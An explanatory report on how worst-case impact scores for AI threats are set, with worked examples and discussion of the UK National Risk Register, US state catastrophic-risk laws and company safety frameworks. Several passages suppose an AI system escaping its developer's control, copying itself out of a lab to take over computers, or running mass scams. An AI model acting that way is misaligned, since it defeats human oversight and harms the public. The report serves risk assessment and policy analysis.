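# Scoring the Worst-Case Impact of AI Threats

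## What a worst-case impact score measures

A worst-case impact score is an estimate of how much harm a threat could do if nobody stopped it. Emergency planners make such estimates for floods and epidemics, and governments, legislators, AI companies and researchers now make them for AI-enabled threats. These threats include a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that an AI system writes or steers, and a pandemic caused by a pathogen that somebody designed with AI help. Another is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The score is a number of deaths, a sum of money, or a level on a scale such as 1 to 5. People use it to decide which threat to prepare for first, how much to spend on a defence, or whether a company may release a model.

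The score is one entry in a threat profile, a structured description of a single threat's cause, route, likelihood and potential harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) breaks the route into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. "Threat" here includes AI risks that have no attacker. Chin prefers the term "risk modelling" for this reason, because "threat modelling" implies an attacker.

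Likelihood is the chance that an event happens, and impact, also called severity, is how bad its consequences are. Assessors state the two separately, so a very improbable threat can still get the top impact score. Keeping them separate is hard because a threat that has occurred can still have many outcomes. A computer worm may die out in an afternoon or shut hospitals for months, so someone has to choose which outcome to score.

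### Three meanings of "worst case"

In one invented threat, a worm written with AI help gets into hospital networks. In another, attackers use an AI system to take over the controls of a large dam above a city. Suppose analysts have agreed on four possible outcomes for each attack, and on the probability of each outcome if the attack succeeds.

| Hospital worm: chance | Hospital worm: deaths | Dam: chance | Dam: deaths |
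|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 50% | 1,000 |
| 25% | 1,000 | 30% | 5,000 |
| 4.9% | 10,000 | 15% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 million | 5% | 50,000 |

The expected impact is the average of the outcomes, each weighted by its chance. The worm's expected impact is 70 + 250 + 490 + 10,000 = 10,810 deaths, so it ranks above the dam, which has an expected impact of 6,000 deaths.

The worst plausible outcome is the worst result that assessors still consider credible. If they set the cutoff at a 1 in 100 chance, the worm loses its last row and scores 10,000 deaths. The dam keeps all its rows and scores 50,000, so it now ranks higher.

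The worst conceivable outcome is the worst one anyone can imagine, however unlikely. By this measure, the worm ranks first again, with 10 million deaths compared with 50,000.

Both measures that depend on probabilities can change greatly when a single number changes. Nearly all of the worm's expected impact comes from its one-in-a-thousand row, which statisticians call a heavy tail. If an analyst cut that chance to 1 in 10,000 and moved the difference to the row above, the expected impact would fall to about 1,800 deaths, well below the dam's. The analyst could not determine from records of past attacks which of the two chances is right. The worst plausible outcome does not depend on that row as long as the line for plausibility stays at 1 in 100, but moving the line to 1 in 2,000 raises the worm's score from 10,000 to 10 million.

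The best measure depends on the decision. Expected impact is useful for comparing the costs and benefits of a defence because it accounts for every outcome. A planner deciding how many hospital beds to keep ready wants a single bad but believable case, such as the British government's "reasonable worst-case scenario".

### The ceiling problem

The bottom row of such a table depends on where the analysts stopped tracing the consequences. The dam scenario stops at 50,000 deaths because a flood can drown only the people who live below the dam. But if the government wrongly blames a nuclear-armed neighbour and retaliates, the same scenario could end in nuclear war, and then perhaps in human extinction. The worst conceivable outcome of a threat is at least as bad as that of anything it might set off, so once knock-on effects count, every threat that could start a great war has a worst case at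 least as bad as that war's.

AI threats reach the top of the scale especially easily. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie (2025) count three outcomes as existential, meaning that humanity could never recover its full potential: extinction, a permanent loss of human power to advanced systems, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. They also expect most real risks to combine several causes, with misuse of a system making misaligned behaviour more likely and competitive pressure making both worse. On that view, an imaginative analyst can describe how almost any serious AI threat could lead to one of these outcomes.

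If "maximum" means worst conceivable, the worm, the dam, the pandemic and the uncontrolled system all get the same score. This is the ceiling problem, and it leaves assessors ranking the threats by likelihood alone. Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that a factor with the same value for every risk doesn't affect the ranking, so assessors could leave it out.

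Adding a level above extinction only postpones the trouble. A candidate exists, since Grey and Segerie describe suffering risks, futures with far more suffering than all of history has held, as a special class of existential risk. But a story that can reach extinction can usually reach that level as well. (Krisper does give a good reason for an extra top level. Raters tend to avoid the ends of a scale, and one more step beyond the intended maximum can draw them out. That helps with timid raters. In the ceiling problem the raters all have a sound argument for choosing the top.)

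One argument for scoring a threat by its worst conceivable outcome is that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time. Grey and Segerie report that some researchers therefore want to give priority to preventing such catastrophes even where the probability is low. This seems to be a good reason to ask whether a threat could cause one at all, but the answer is only yes or no, so it doesn't rank the threats that could.

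### What a definition has to fix

The worst plausible outcome is therefore the most workable meaning of "worst case" for a ranking. But "plausible" is open to interpretation, so two careful assessors can agree on every fact about a threat and still give it scores that differ by a factor of a hundred.

Most of the gap usually comes from assumptions about the defences. "If nobody stopped it" cannot be literally true of anything that happens in a hospital. Suppose the worm kills 100 patients for each day that the computers are down. If technicians restore them from backups in ten days, 1,000 people die. If the worm has also reached the backups and the repair takes a hundred days, 10,000 die, even though the worm has spread no further into the wards. The non-containment assumption states which defences are down and for how long. If an analyst assumes that every defence fails permanently, including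 the nurses' return to paper charts, the score again describes the worst conceivable outcome. Comparisons between threats are fair only if the assumptions match. A worm scored without any software repairs will look worse than a pandemic scored with vaccines, regardless of which threat is actually worse.

The time horizon matters most for slow harms. Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. If a score included only harm within one year, a gradual loss of control would score near zero, even if it ended just as badly as a sudden one.

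A score also depends on whose losses it counts. A company may count its own losses and those of its customers, while a national government may count those of its citizens. If the worm spreads to twelve countries, each government that counts only deaths at home will record a fraction of the harm. Chin makes a related distinction between risks that affect only the people directly involved and risks that also affect third parties.

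A usable definition also has to state where it stops counting knock-on harm. It might include deaths from missed hospital treatment, for instance, but not deaths from the recession afterwards. Chin gives mass unemployment through automation as an example of a direct effect, and the political breakdown that might follow as a second-order effect. He adds that discussions of AI risk often neglect second-order effects. Leaving them out understates the damage, but including them all brings back the ceiling problem.

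Recovery is the hardest of these to express as a number. Grey and Segerie use it to separate catastrophic risks from existential ones. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population and humanity can still recover. One of their examples is the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people. A permanent tyranny might kill fewer people than that and still be an existential risk, so a death count doesn't capture the difference between the two categories.

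Authors define "catastrophic" differently. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at ten per cent of humanity, about 800 million people, but also write that catastrophic risks affect "millions to billions". They count everyone affected, including the unemployed as well as the dead. Chin's threshold is several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. Two assessors could therefore both write "catastrophic" in a threat profile but mean impacts that differ by a factor of a hundred and are measured in different units.

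### Levels that rank and levels that multiply

Few assessors have figures as exact as those in the table above, so many use severity levels, each of which usually covers a range of deaths or losses. Which calculations are valid depends on the type of scale, and Krisper uses the types defined by the psychologist S. S. Stevens. An ordinal scale only ranks things, as school grades do. On an interval scale, such as temperature, differences are also meaningful. On a ratio scale, such as weight, ratios are meaningful too, so one thing can be twice as heavy as another. Deaths are on a ratio scale. "Minor", "serious" and "catastrophic" are on an ordinal scale, even when they are relabelled 1, 2 and 3. Krisper criticizes assessors for multiplying such numbers when they would never multiply the words the numbers replace.

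On a logarithmic scale, each step multiplies the harm by a fixed factor, often ten. This suits threats whose outcomes range from a handful of deaths to billions, because about ten levels cover the whole range. It also means that careless arithmetic produces much larger errors. If level 2 stands for 100 deaths, level 3 for 1,000 and level 6 for a million, two events at level 3 kill 2,000 people in total, but adding their levels gives 6, or a million deaths. Averaging causes a similar problem. If one expert rates a threat at level 2 and another at level 6, the average level is 4, or 10,000 deaths, while the average of the two death counts is about 500,000. The median of a panel's ratings is safer than the mean because it depends only on the order of the ratings.

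Adding a level for likelihood to a level for impact is valid only if both scales are logarithmic and every step on them stands for the same exact factor. The addition then amounts to multiplying likelihood by impact, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. In practice the steps are vaguer. Krisper's example is ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, in which engineers add ranks for severity, exposure and controllability, all three roughly logarithmic. One exposure rank covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more. A situation that comes up six times a year could go in either. Near a boundary, a difference of one rank can move a product from the strictest class to the next strictest and halve the work of developing it.

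A risk matrix, a table that turns a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority, can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper takes an example from the risk analyst Tony Cox in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the ounce counts as negligible and the ten pounds as marginal or critical, so the weekly spill gets the higher priority. Over a week, the small leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel and the large one loses ten. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) observed that such matrices were used in fields from terrorism analysis to highway construction, and that little rigorous research had checked whether they improved decisions.

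A scale that mixes several kinds of harm also needs anchors, which are examples or numbers that fix what each level means for each kind of harm. Failure mode and effects analysis, a common engineering method, rates annoyances, failures of secondary functions, failures of primary functions and failures of safety on a single scale from 1 to 10. Krisper objects that this merges four scales into one. The problem is worse for an AI scale that covers deaths, financial losses and lost freedoms.

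Krisper would replace levels with ranges and probability distributions. The usual reply is that levels are all that is left when data are scarce, as they often are for AI threats. The hospital worm gives some support to both sides. Its expected impact depended on a probability that nobody could have measured, so the precise figure of 10,810 deserved little trust. But giving a range for that probability would at least show how uncertain the analyst is, which "level 4" alone would hide.

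### Putting deaths and dollars on one scale

Some threats mainly kill people and others mainly destroy property or income. To compare them, an analyst needs an exchange rate between deaths and money. The usual one is the value of a statistical life, which governments and analysts use to put a monetary value on a small reduction in many people's risk of death. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guidance page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives an example in which 100,000 people are asked how much they would each pay to lower their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. If the average answer is $100, the group would pay $10 million in total for a reduction in risk that prevents one death on average. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life, not the amount anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

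Economists get the underlying figures from surveys, from what people pay for safety equipment, and from the extra wages workers accept for dangerous jobs. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the US health department's central value as $14.1 million, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million. The Australian government's figure, in the Office of Impact Analysis' *Value of statistical life* (2026), is A$5.9 million. The worm's 10,000 deaths therefore come to $141 billion at the central US value, with a range of $66 billion to $215 billion, and to A$59 billion at the Australian value.

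The figures depend on income as well as on method. In *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) put the 2024 average across the member states of the World Health Organization at 3.76 million international dollars, a unit that adjusts for price differences between countries. They warn that analysts must also show how benefits and costs fall on different populations. Without that breakdown, a monetary score based on national values will rate a pandemic in poor countries as a smaller disaster than an equally deadly one in rich countries. The figures also change over time. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) lists $9.1 million for 2012 and $13.7 million for 2024.

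Agencies can also stop using monetary values. In January 2026 the EPA announced that it would no longer put a money value on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles, citing uncertainty in the estimates. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) notes that this leaves those effects with no monetary value in the agency's analysis.

The value of a statistical life is meant for small changes in risk, so it is poorly suited to measuring mass death. The EPA's page describes risk reductions of up to 1 in 1,000 a year, and the agency's guidelines of December 2024 refer to "marginal changes in relatively small risks". The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) describes the British counterpart, the value of a prevented fatality, in much the same terms. A person who pays $100 to remove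 a risk of 1 in 100,000 would have to pay $1 million, at the same rate, to remove a risk of 1 in 10, and most people do not have $1 million. Valuing all eight billion lives at the global average gives about 30 quadrillion international dollars, more than a hundred times what the world produces in a year. Multiplying by the number of dead also leaves out the collapse of the institutions that would have looked after the survivors. Neither Kearsley nor the Office of Impact Analysis offers a separate value for events that kill very many people at once.

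The method can still be properly applied to a catastrophe before it happens. Suppose a vaccine programme lowers each citizen's yearly chance of dying in an engineered pandemic from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. Each citizen is then weighing a small sum against a small risk, which is the choice that the surveys and wage studies measure. That calculation already includes the likelihood of the pandemic. A worst-case impact score leaves the likelihood out and assumes the pandemic is under way, when the risk to each person may no longer be small.

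## The reasonable worst-case scenario in the UK National Risk Register

The British government scores floods, terrorist attacks, cyberattacks and pandemics on one impact scale and publishes the results in the National Risk Register, the public version of its classified National Security Risk Assessment. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026 and has 95 entries.

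### How officials build a scenario

Each entry describes a reasonable worst-case scenario. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Each scenario is a short narrative with figures, such as how many people fall ill or how long the power stays off.

Every risk has an owner, usually a government department, and the owner writes the scenario. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released an earlier set of instructions to these owners as evidence. Under those instructions, an owner starts from intelligence reports, data or historical precedent and consults specialists inside and outside government. A Cabinet Office team can then challenge the draft. The officials who designed the process wanted the same kind of scenario for every risk, so that nobody would compare the best case of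 one with the worst case of another.

The instructions also set a numerical threshold for plausibility. In general, a risk qualifies if there is evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that it will happen in the next year. An attack can also qualify if there is credible evidence that somebody has the intent and capability to carry it out, and that Britain is vulnerable. The numerical threshold is so low that a flood with a yearly chance of 1 in 50 and a far worse one with a chance of 1 in 50,000 would both meet it. The owner and the reviewers use their judgement to choose between them.

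The score mostly excludes knock-on effects. The instructions tell owners to note that a storm makes flooding more likely, or that a cold spell makes a fuel shortage worse, but officials score only single events. This avoids the ceiling problem, since no owner can extend a dam failure into a nuclear war, but it also means that nobody scores a cyberattack that coincides with a pandemic.

### The impact scale

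Officials score each scenario from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, lists them as human welfare, behaviour (including public outrage), essential services, the economy, the environment, security, and international relations. Most dimensions contain several indicators. Human welfare, for example, includes deaths, casualties, and the number of people who need evacuation or shelter. Officials mainly score harm inside the UK, even when the event happens abroad.

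The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives the thresholds for three indicators:

| Level | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | hundreds of millions |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | billions |
| 5, catastrophic | more than 1,000 | more than 2,000 | tens of billions |

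The small overlaps in the casualties column are in the original. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives matching upper limits for a "moderate" impact in the 2026 edition. The numbers matter more than the labels because the labels have changed. In an older assessment that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, level 1 was "limited" and level 2 was "minor", the reverse of today's order.

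The scale is logarithmic, but each level multiplies deaths by about five and money by ten, so the implied monetary value of a life rises with the level. At the bottom of level 1, one death ranks with a loss of about £1 million. At the bottom of level 5, about 1,000 deaths rank with £10 billion, or £10 million per death. This is probably a side effect of choosing round numbers, since it would be odd to value each life ten times as highly in an event that kills more people.

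A bigger difficulty for extreme threats is that level 5 has no upper limit. An attack that kills 1,500 people and a pandemic that kills 840,000 get the same score for deaths, and human extinction would get it too. This may do little harm for the government's purposes, because an event at level 5 is likely to need its own plan however far above the threshold it falls. But anyone ranking the worst AI threats faces the ceiling problem again.

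### Scoring a pandemic

In the pandemic scenario, for example, half the population falls ill. Of those with symptoms, 4% need hospital care and 2.5% die. In a population of about 67 million, that means 33.5 million people ill, 1.34 million in hospital and roughly 840,000 dead. The *Pandemic preparedness strategy* from the British health department (DHSC) repeats these totals from the 2025 register, and the 2026 guide keeps the assumption that up to half the population has symptoms.

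In its 2023 entry, the Cabinet Office states the non-containment assumption explicitly. It calls the scenario "unmitigated" and does not assume that people will change their behaviour or that government measures will reduce transmission.

The detailed scores are normally secret, but the Inquiry has published some from the classified assessment behind the 2023 edition. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Human, Animal and Plant Disease* (2024) includes the points for a pandemic and for a smaller outbreak of a new infectious disease:

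| Dimension | Maximum points | Pandemic: points | Outbreak: points | Outbreak: score (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 10 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Economy | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Environment | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Essential services | 45 | 35 | 17 | 5 |
| Human welfare | 35 | 30 | 10 | 4 |
| International order | 25 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Security | 20 | 13 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 145 | 103 | 48 | |
| Final impact score | | 5 | 4 | 4 |

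Each indicator is worth up to five points, and a dimension seems to take the score of its worst indicator. The outbreak received only 17 of the 45 points for essential services but still scored 5 there, which an average could not produce. Its human welfare score also fits. The scenario has up to 2,000 cases and a quarter of the patients die, so the death toll is about 500, which is level 4.

The last step, combining the seven scores into one, is harder to reconstruct. If officials took the highest score, the outbreak would get a 5, but its final score is 4. If they took a plain average, the outbreak would get 3.1 and the pandemic at most 4.3, which round to 3 and 4, both one level too low. The median fits both entries, and so does an average that leaves out the zero for the environment. Two entries are too few to show which rule officials used, if they used either. The Cabinet Office's methodology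 states only that officials combine the scores, and the government's 2026 guide describes the result as "driven by the most severe consequences". An outsider therefore can't recalculate a published score, or check whether a change in it came from new evidence or a new formula.

The two entries also rest on opposite assumptions about defences. For the pandemic, officials assume no effective government response. For the outbreak, they assume that border measures, isolation and contact tracing bring the disease under control within two to six months, and they treat a failure to contain it as a separate risk. The gap between 4 and 5 therefore reflects the assumed success of the response as well as the nature of the disease.

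The pandemic's likelihood score is also questionable. Officials put it at level 4, a 5–25% chance within five years, and the register defines likelihood as the chance of the scenario itself. Taken literally, the score implies a pandemic with 840,000 British deaths roughly once every 20 to 100 years. That seems high for an unusually severe pandemic, and the score may be closer to the chance of any pandemic.

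### Highest score, average or weighted sum

The choice of combining rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose assessors give the dam attack and the hospital worm from the previous section these invented scores on three dimensions:

| | Human welfare | Economy | Essential services | Highest | Average | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam attack | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Hospital worm | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.7 | 3.4 |

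The dam ranks first by its highest score, and the worm ranks first by its average. The weighted sum gives human welfare 60% and the other two dimensions 20% each, which puts the dam first. If human welfare counted for 50%, the worm would rank first. The order flips at about 56%, and an assessor cannot use facts about dams or worms to decide whether the weight should be above or below that.

Taking the highest score prevents mild results on other dimensions from hiding a terrible result on one. But it ignores breadth, so a threat that scores 5 on one dimension ties with a threat that scores 5 on all of them. It also puts more threats in the top level.

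An average takes account of breadth, but it lowers a threat's score for each kind of harm the threat doesn't cause. A pandemic scores lower because it doesn't harm the environment, and would score lower still if officials added another dimension that it doesn't affect. Averaging also treats ordinal levels as if they were evenly spaced. The UK government used this method in the 2015 edition of its *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, where the overall impact was the mean of five scores.

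A weighted sum at least makes the value judgement explicit, if somebody chooses the weights deliberately. Simply adding up points sets the weights by accident, according to how many indicators each category has. In the classified table, essential services have nine indicators and can contribute 45 of the 145 points, while the economy has one and can contribute only 5. If officials ranked risks by total points, a complete collapse of essential services would count nine times as much as the worst economic loss on the scale.

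The highest score on any dimension seems the best starting point for a worst-case score, as long as the other scores appear beside it so that readers can see whether a 5 means mass death or a week of heavy financial losses.

The register also averages across threats. To protect sensitive information, officials group some risks and plot only the group's average impact and likelihood. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, pointed out that the 2023 edition rated cyberattacks on infrastructure "moderate" as a group but rated failure of the national electricity system "catastrophic", even though a cyberattack could cause that failure. The 2025 edition still rated the group "moderate". The grouping may be justified on security grounds, but the published score doesn't show how severe the worst attack in the group could be.

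### Where AI appears

AI-enabled cyberattacks would fall into that group. The 2025 register has no scored scenario for AI itself, and none of the additions the government described in its 2026 guide is about an AI system acting outside human control.

Officials treat AI mainly as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. The 1-to-5 scale is for acute risks, which are distinct events that call for an emergency response. The UK government covers chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic risks analysis*, which groups 26 of them into seven themes. It separates the two types because it considers that estimates of probability and impact work less well for slow, widespread problems, so officials explore how those problems might develop instead.

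In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The minister replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the separate analysis also covered it. He added that the government keeps all the risks in the register under review.

The 2026 edition does give AI a larger role as a contributor to other risks. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) announced new entries for cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems and linked them to the spread of more sophisticated AI. Owners of acute risks must now show how chronic risks such as AI could make their scenarios worse.

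The register exists to help people prepare for consequences that different causes share, which is a good argument for this approach. A hospital without computers needs paper records and working backups whether a person or an AI system wrote the worm. The argument is weaker if AI makes the event larger, because an attacker who can hit every hospital trust at once may cause a disaster that the existing scenario doesn't cover.

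It doesn't work at all for a sudden loss of control. An AI system that copies itself out of a laboratory and takes over other computers within days would be an acute event by the government's own definition. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, similarly complained that the 2023 edition listed no acute AI risks, even though AI could worsen accidents and cyberattacks. The obstacle is probably a lack of evidence. Under the earlier instructions, officials could leave out a risk if nobody had enough evidence to assess it, and there is no historical record from which to estimate the yearly chance of losing control of an AI system. A missing score therefore doesn't mean that officials judged the threat to be small.

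### The test of Covid-19

Before 2023, the pandemic entry described influenza. Officials worked from the influenza pandemics of the twentieth century, according to a planning document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). They assumed that up to half the population would have symptoms and that up to 2.5% of those people would die, giving a total of around 750,000 deaths. The planners warned that combining the figures could mislead, since a pandemic was relatively unlikely to have both rates at their highest. But pandemics much worse than the scenario were possible, according to another document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), because nobody had found a link between how easily influenza spreads and how severe it is.

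Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, far fewer than the estimated 750,000. Lockdowns and vaccines prevented many deaths, and the scenario assumed no such measures, so the lower toll doesn't show that the estimate was too high. The pandemic did test how planners had used the scenario.

Heather Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, published its first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*, in July 2024. She concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had relied too heavily on a single scenario, an influenza pandemic, and their plans were inadequate for a coronavirus. She recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk instead of depending on a single reasonable worst-case scenario.

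Her other criticism was that planners had taken the scenario's consequences as given and concentrated on coping with them, when they should also have asked how to stop the disease from spreading. A planner who starts from 750,000 deaths will think about mortuaries and absent staff, but is less likely to think of mass testing or border controls, because the scenario already assumes that nothing has reduced the spread.

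It can still be reasonable to leave the response out of an impact score. If each department assumed its own defences would work, the best-defended risks would look harmless, and the government might then cut the defences. But it is a mistake to use the same score as a forecast. Comparing it with a second score, for the same pathogen with testing and isolation in place, would show how much harm those measures could prevent and give the government a reason to fund them.

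The government published its reply in January 2025. In that year's register, it explained that officials had relied on influenza because they expected a plan for it to overlap considerably with plans for other airborne diseases. They were partly right, since any such disease fills hospitals and keeps staff at home. The government also promised to change its worst-case scenarios "to include multiple and varied scenarios" when assessing impacts. In June, an update from the UK government (2025) described new ministerial oversight and clearer responsibility for each catastrophic risk.

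The published pandemic score has changed less than this suggests. Officials had already rewritten the entry for 2023 to describe a more generic disease, with a novel coronavirus and a sexually transmitted infection among the variations, but they kept the old influenza rates. In the scenario, half the population still falls ill and 2.5% of those people die, so the rise from 750,000 deaths to 840,000 matches population growth from about 60 million to 67 million. The pandemic still has a single position on the 2026 matrix, whereas outbreaks of animal disease had four in the 2025 edition, one each for foot and mouth disease, bird flu, African horse sickness and African swine fever.

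The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws on its review of the government's method, had recommended using scenarios differently, to explore uncertainty. The health department has moved some way towards this. Its pandemic strategy still quotes the figure of 840,000 deaths, but it also starts from the principle that a future pandemic could spread by more than one route and that the groups most at risk differ each time.

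## Single harm thresholds in laws and company safety frameworks

Some rules replace the impact scale with a single threshold. They class harm above it as "catastrophic" or "severe" and do not cover harm below it. Three American states have written such a threshold into law, and several AI companies use one in their safety frameworks, the documents that explain how they will keep their models' risks acceptable. The threshold doesn't help rank threats, since a poisoning that injures 51 people and the extinction of humanity fall on the same side of it. Legislators use it to decide which risks a company must assess, and companies use it to decide which dangers are serious enough to track.

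### The line in state law

California's Senate Bill 53, signed on 29 September 2025, is the model for the other two. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model "will materially contribute" to "the death of, or serious injury to ..." or to more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property", whether "tangible or intangible". A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

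The harm must also arise from "a single incident" in which the model behaves in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

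The legislature excluded harm from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. It also excluded harm from lawful activity by the federal government, and harm that a model and other software cause together if the model's contribution was not material.

The other two states copied this definition. New York did so in the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which amended the RAISE Act, and Illinois did so in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three versions "virtually identical" in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

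Only California's law is in force so far. New York's governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day, but companies there don't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until 2028. Capitol News Illinois reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, which would make their harm threshold close to a national one. Congress could still override it, though no federal statute had done so by late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

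These thresholds have changed over time. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, set its threshold at "mass casualties" or $500 million in damage. An earlier draft of SB 53 set it at more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property", according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final law halves the number of people and words the financial loss differently, which matters for the outage described below.

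The definition is much more exact about impact than about likelihood. "Foreseeable and material" plays the same role as "plausible" in "worst plausible outcome", but the statute gives no probability for it, whereas the British instructions use 1 in 100,000. The statute also doesn't include a non-containment assumption, so a company that trusts the hospitals' backups could put the hospital worm below the threshold while one that trusts them less puts it far above.

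### Europe and the companies

The European Union has no such number. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage "systemic risk", which it defines by a model's reach and its possible effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires a safety framework. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code lets each company define its own risk tiers and decide which are acceptable.

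Companies have set very different thresholds. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI compared the frameworks of twelve developers, and the thresholds below come from the versions they assessed. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI sets a threshold for misuse but not for loss of control. Its misuse threshold is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damages, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberterrorist attack on critical infrastructure.

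Meta lists the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams, but gives no totals for the harm. Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defines neither "heightened" nor "severe".

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2, and the security and misuse standards they quote from it refer to "catastrophic harm" without a number. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and replaced version 2.2 in February 2026, so for a time two of its documents largely overlapped.

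A company may set a higher harm threshold for its own purposes, but the legal threshold still applies. California requires large developers to explain how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. A developer that tracks only threats to thousands of people would still have to address a chemical attack that might injure 60.

### Dollars per casualty

A law or framework that sets one threshold in people and another in money implies an exchange rate between them. The last column shows this rate, the money divided by the number of people.

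| Source of the line | People | Money | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion in property | $20 million per casualty |
| Earlier draft of SB 53 | more than 100 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion in money or property | $10 million per casualty |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "mass casualties" | $500 million | none |
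| xAI, misuse only | more than 100 killed | more than $1 billion | $10 million per death |
| OpenAI | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions | about $100 million per casualty |

OpenAI's rate is very rough. It assumes 2,000 people and $200 billion, the lowest figures that fit OpenAI's wording. The rate falls to $22 million per person with 9,000 people and $200 billion, and rises to $450 million with 2,000 people and $900 billion.

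The rates for the states and xAI are close to the $14.1 million that the US health department uses as its central value of a statistical life. At that value, 50 deaths come to $705 million, not far below the states' $1 billion threshold for property damage. The states also count serious injuries, though, so 51 people with broken legs would rank with $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's two thresholds are further apart. Two thousand deaths come to $28 billion, about a seventh of $200 billion, so deaths reach OpenAI's threshold at a much lower dollar value than economic losses do. That may be deliberate, since economic losses, unlike deaths, can be recovered, but it may also come from picking two round phrases.

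The thresholds also differ widely from one another. Even at the lowest reading, OpenAI's is about 40 times as high as the states' in number of people harmed and 200 times as high in financial damage. "Catastrophic" in a California filing therefore describes a smaller event than "severe" does in OpenAI's framework, although "catastrophic" sounds worse.

### What the words leave out

None of the three laws defines "single incident". A chemical attack on one evening clearly qualifies, but a fraud campaign might not. Suppose an AI system that has escaped its user's control runs a million scams and takes $2,000 from each victim. The total loss is $2 billion, but if a court treated each scam as a separate incident, none would come close to the threshold. The same problem arises if 200 unrelated conversations with a chatbot lead to 200 deaths over a year. Meta's list covers the fraud campaign because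 it refers to widespread damage and doesn't require a single event.

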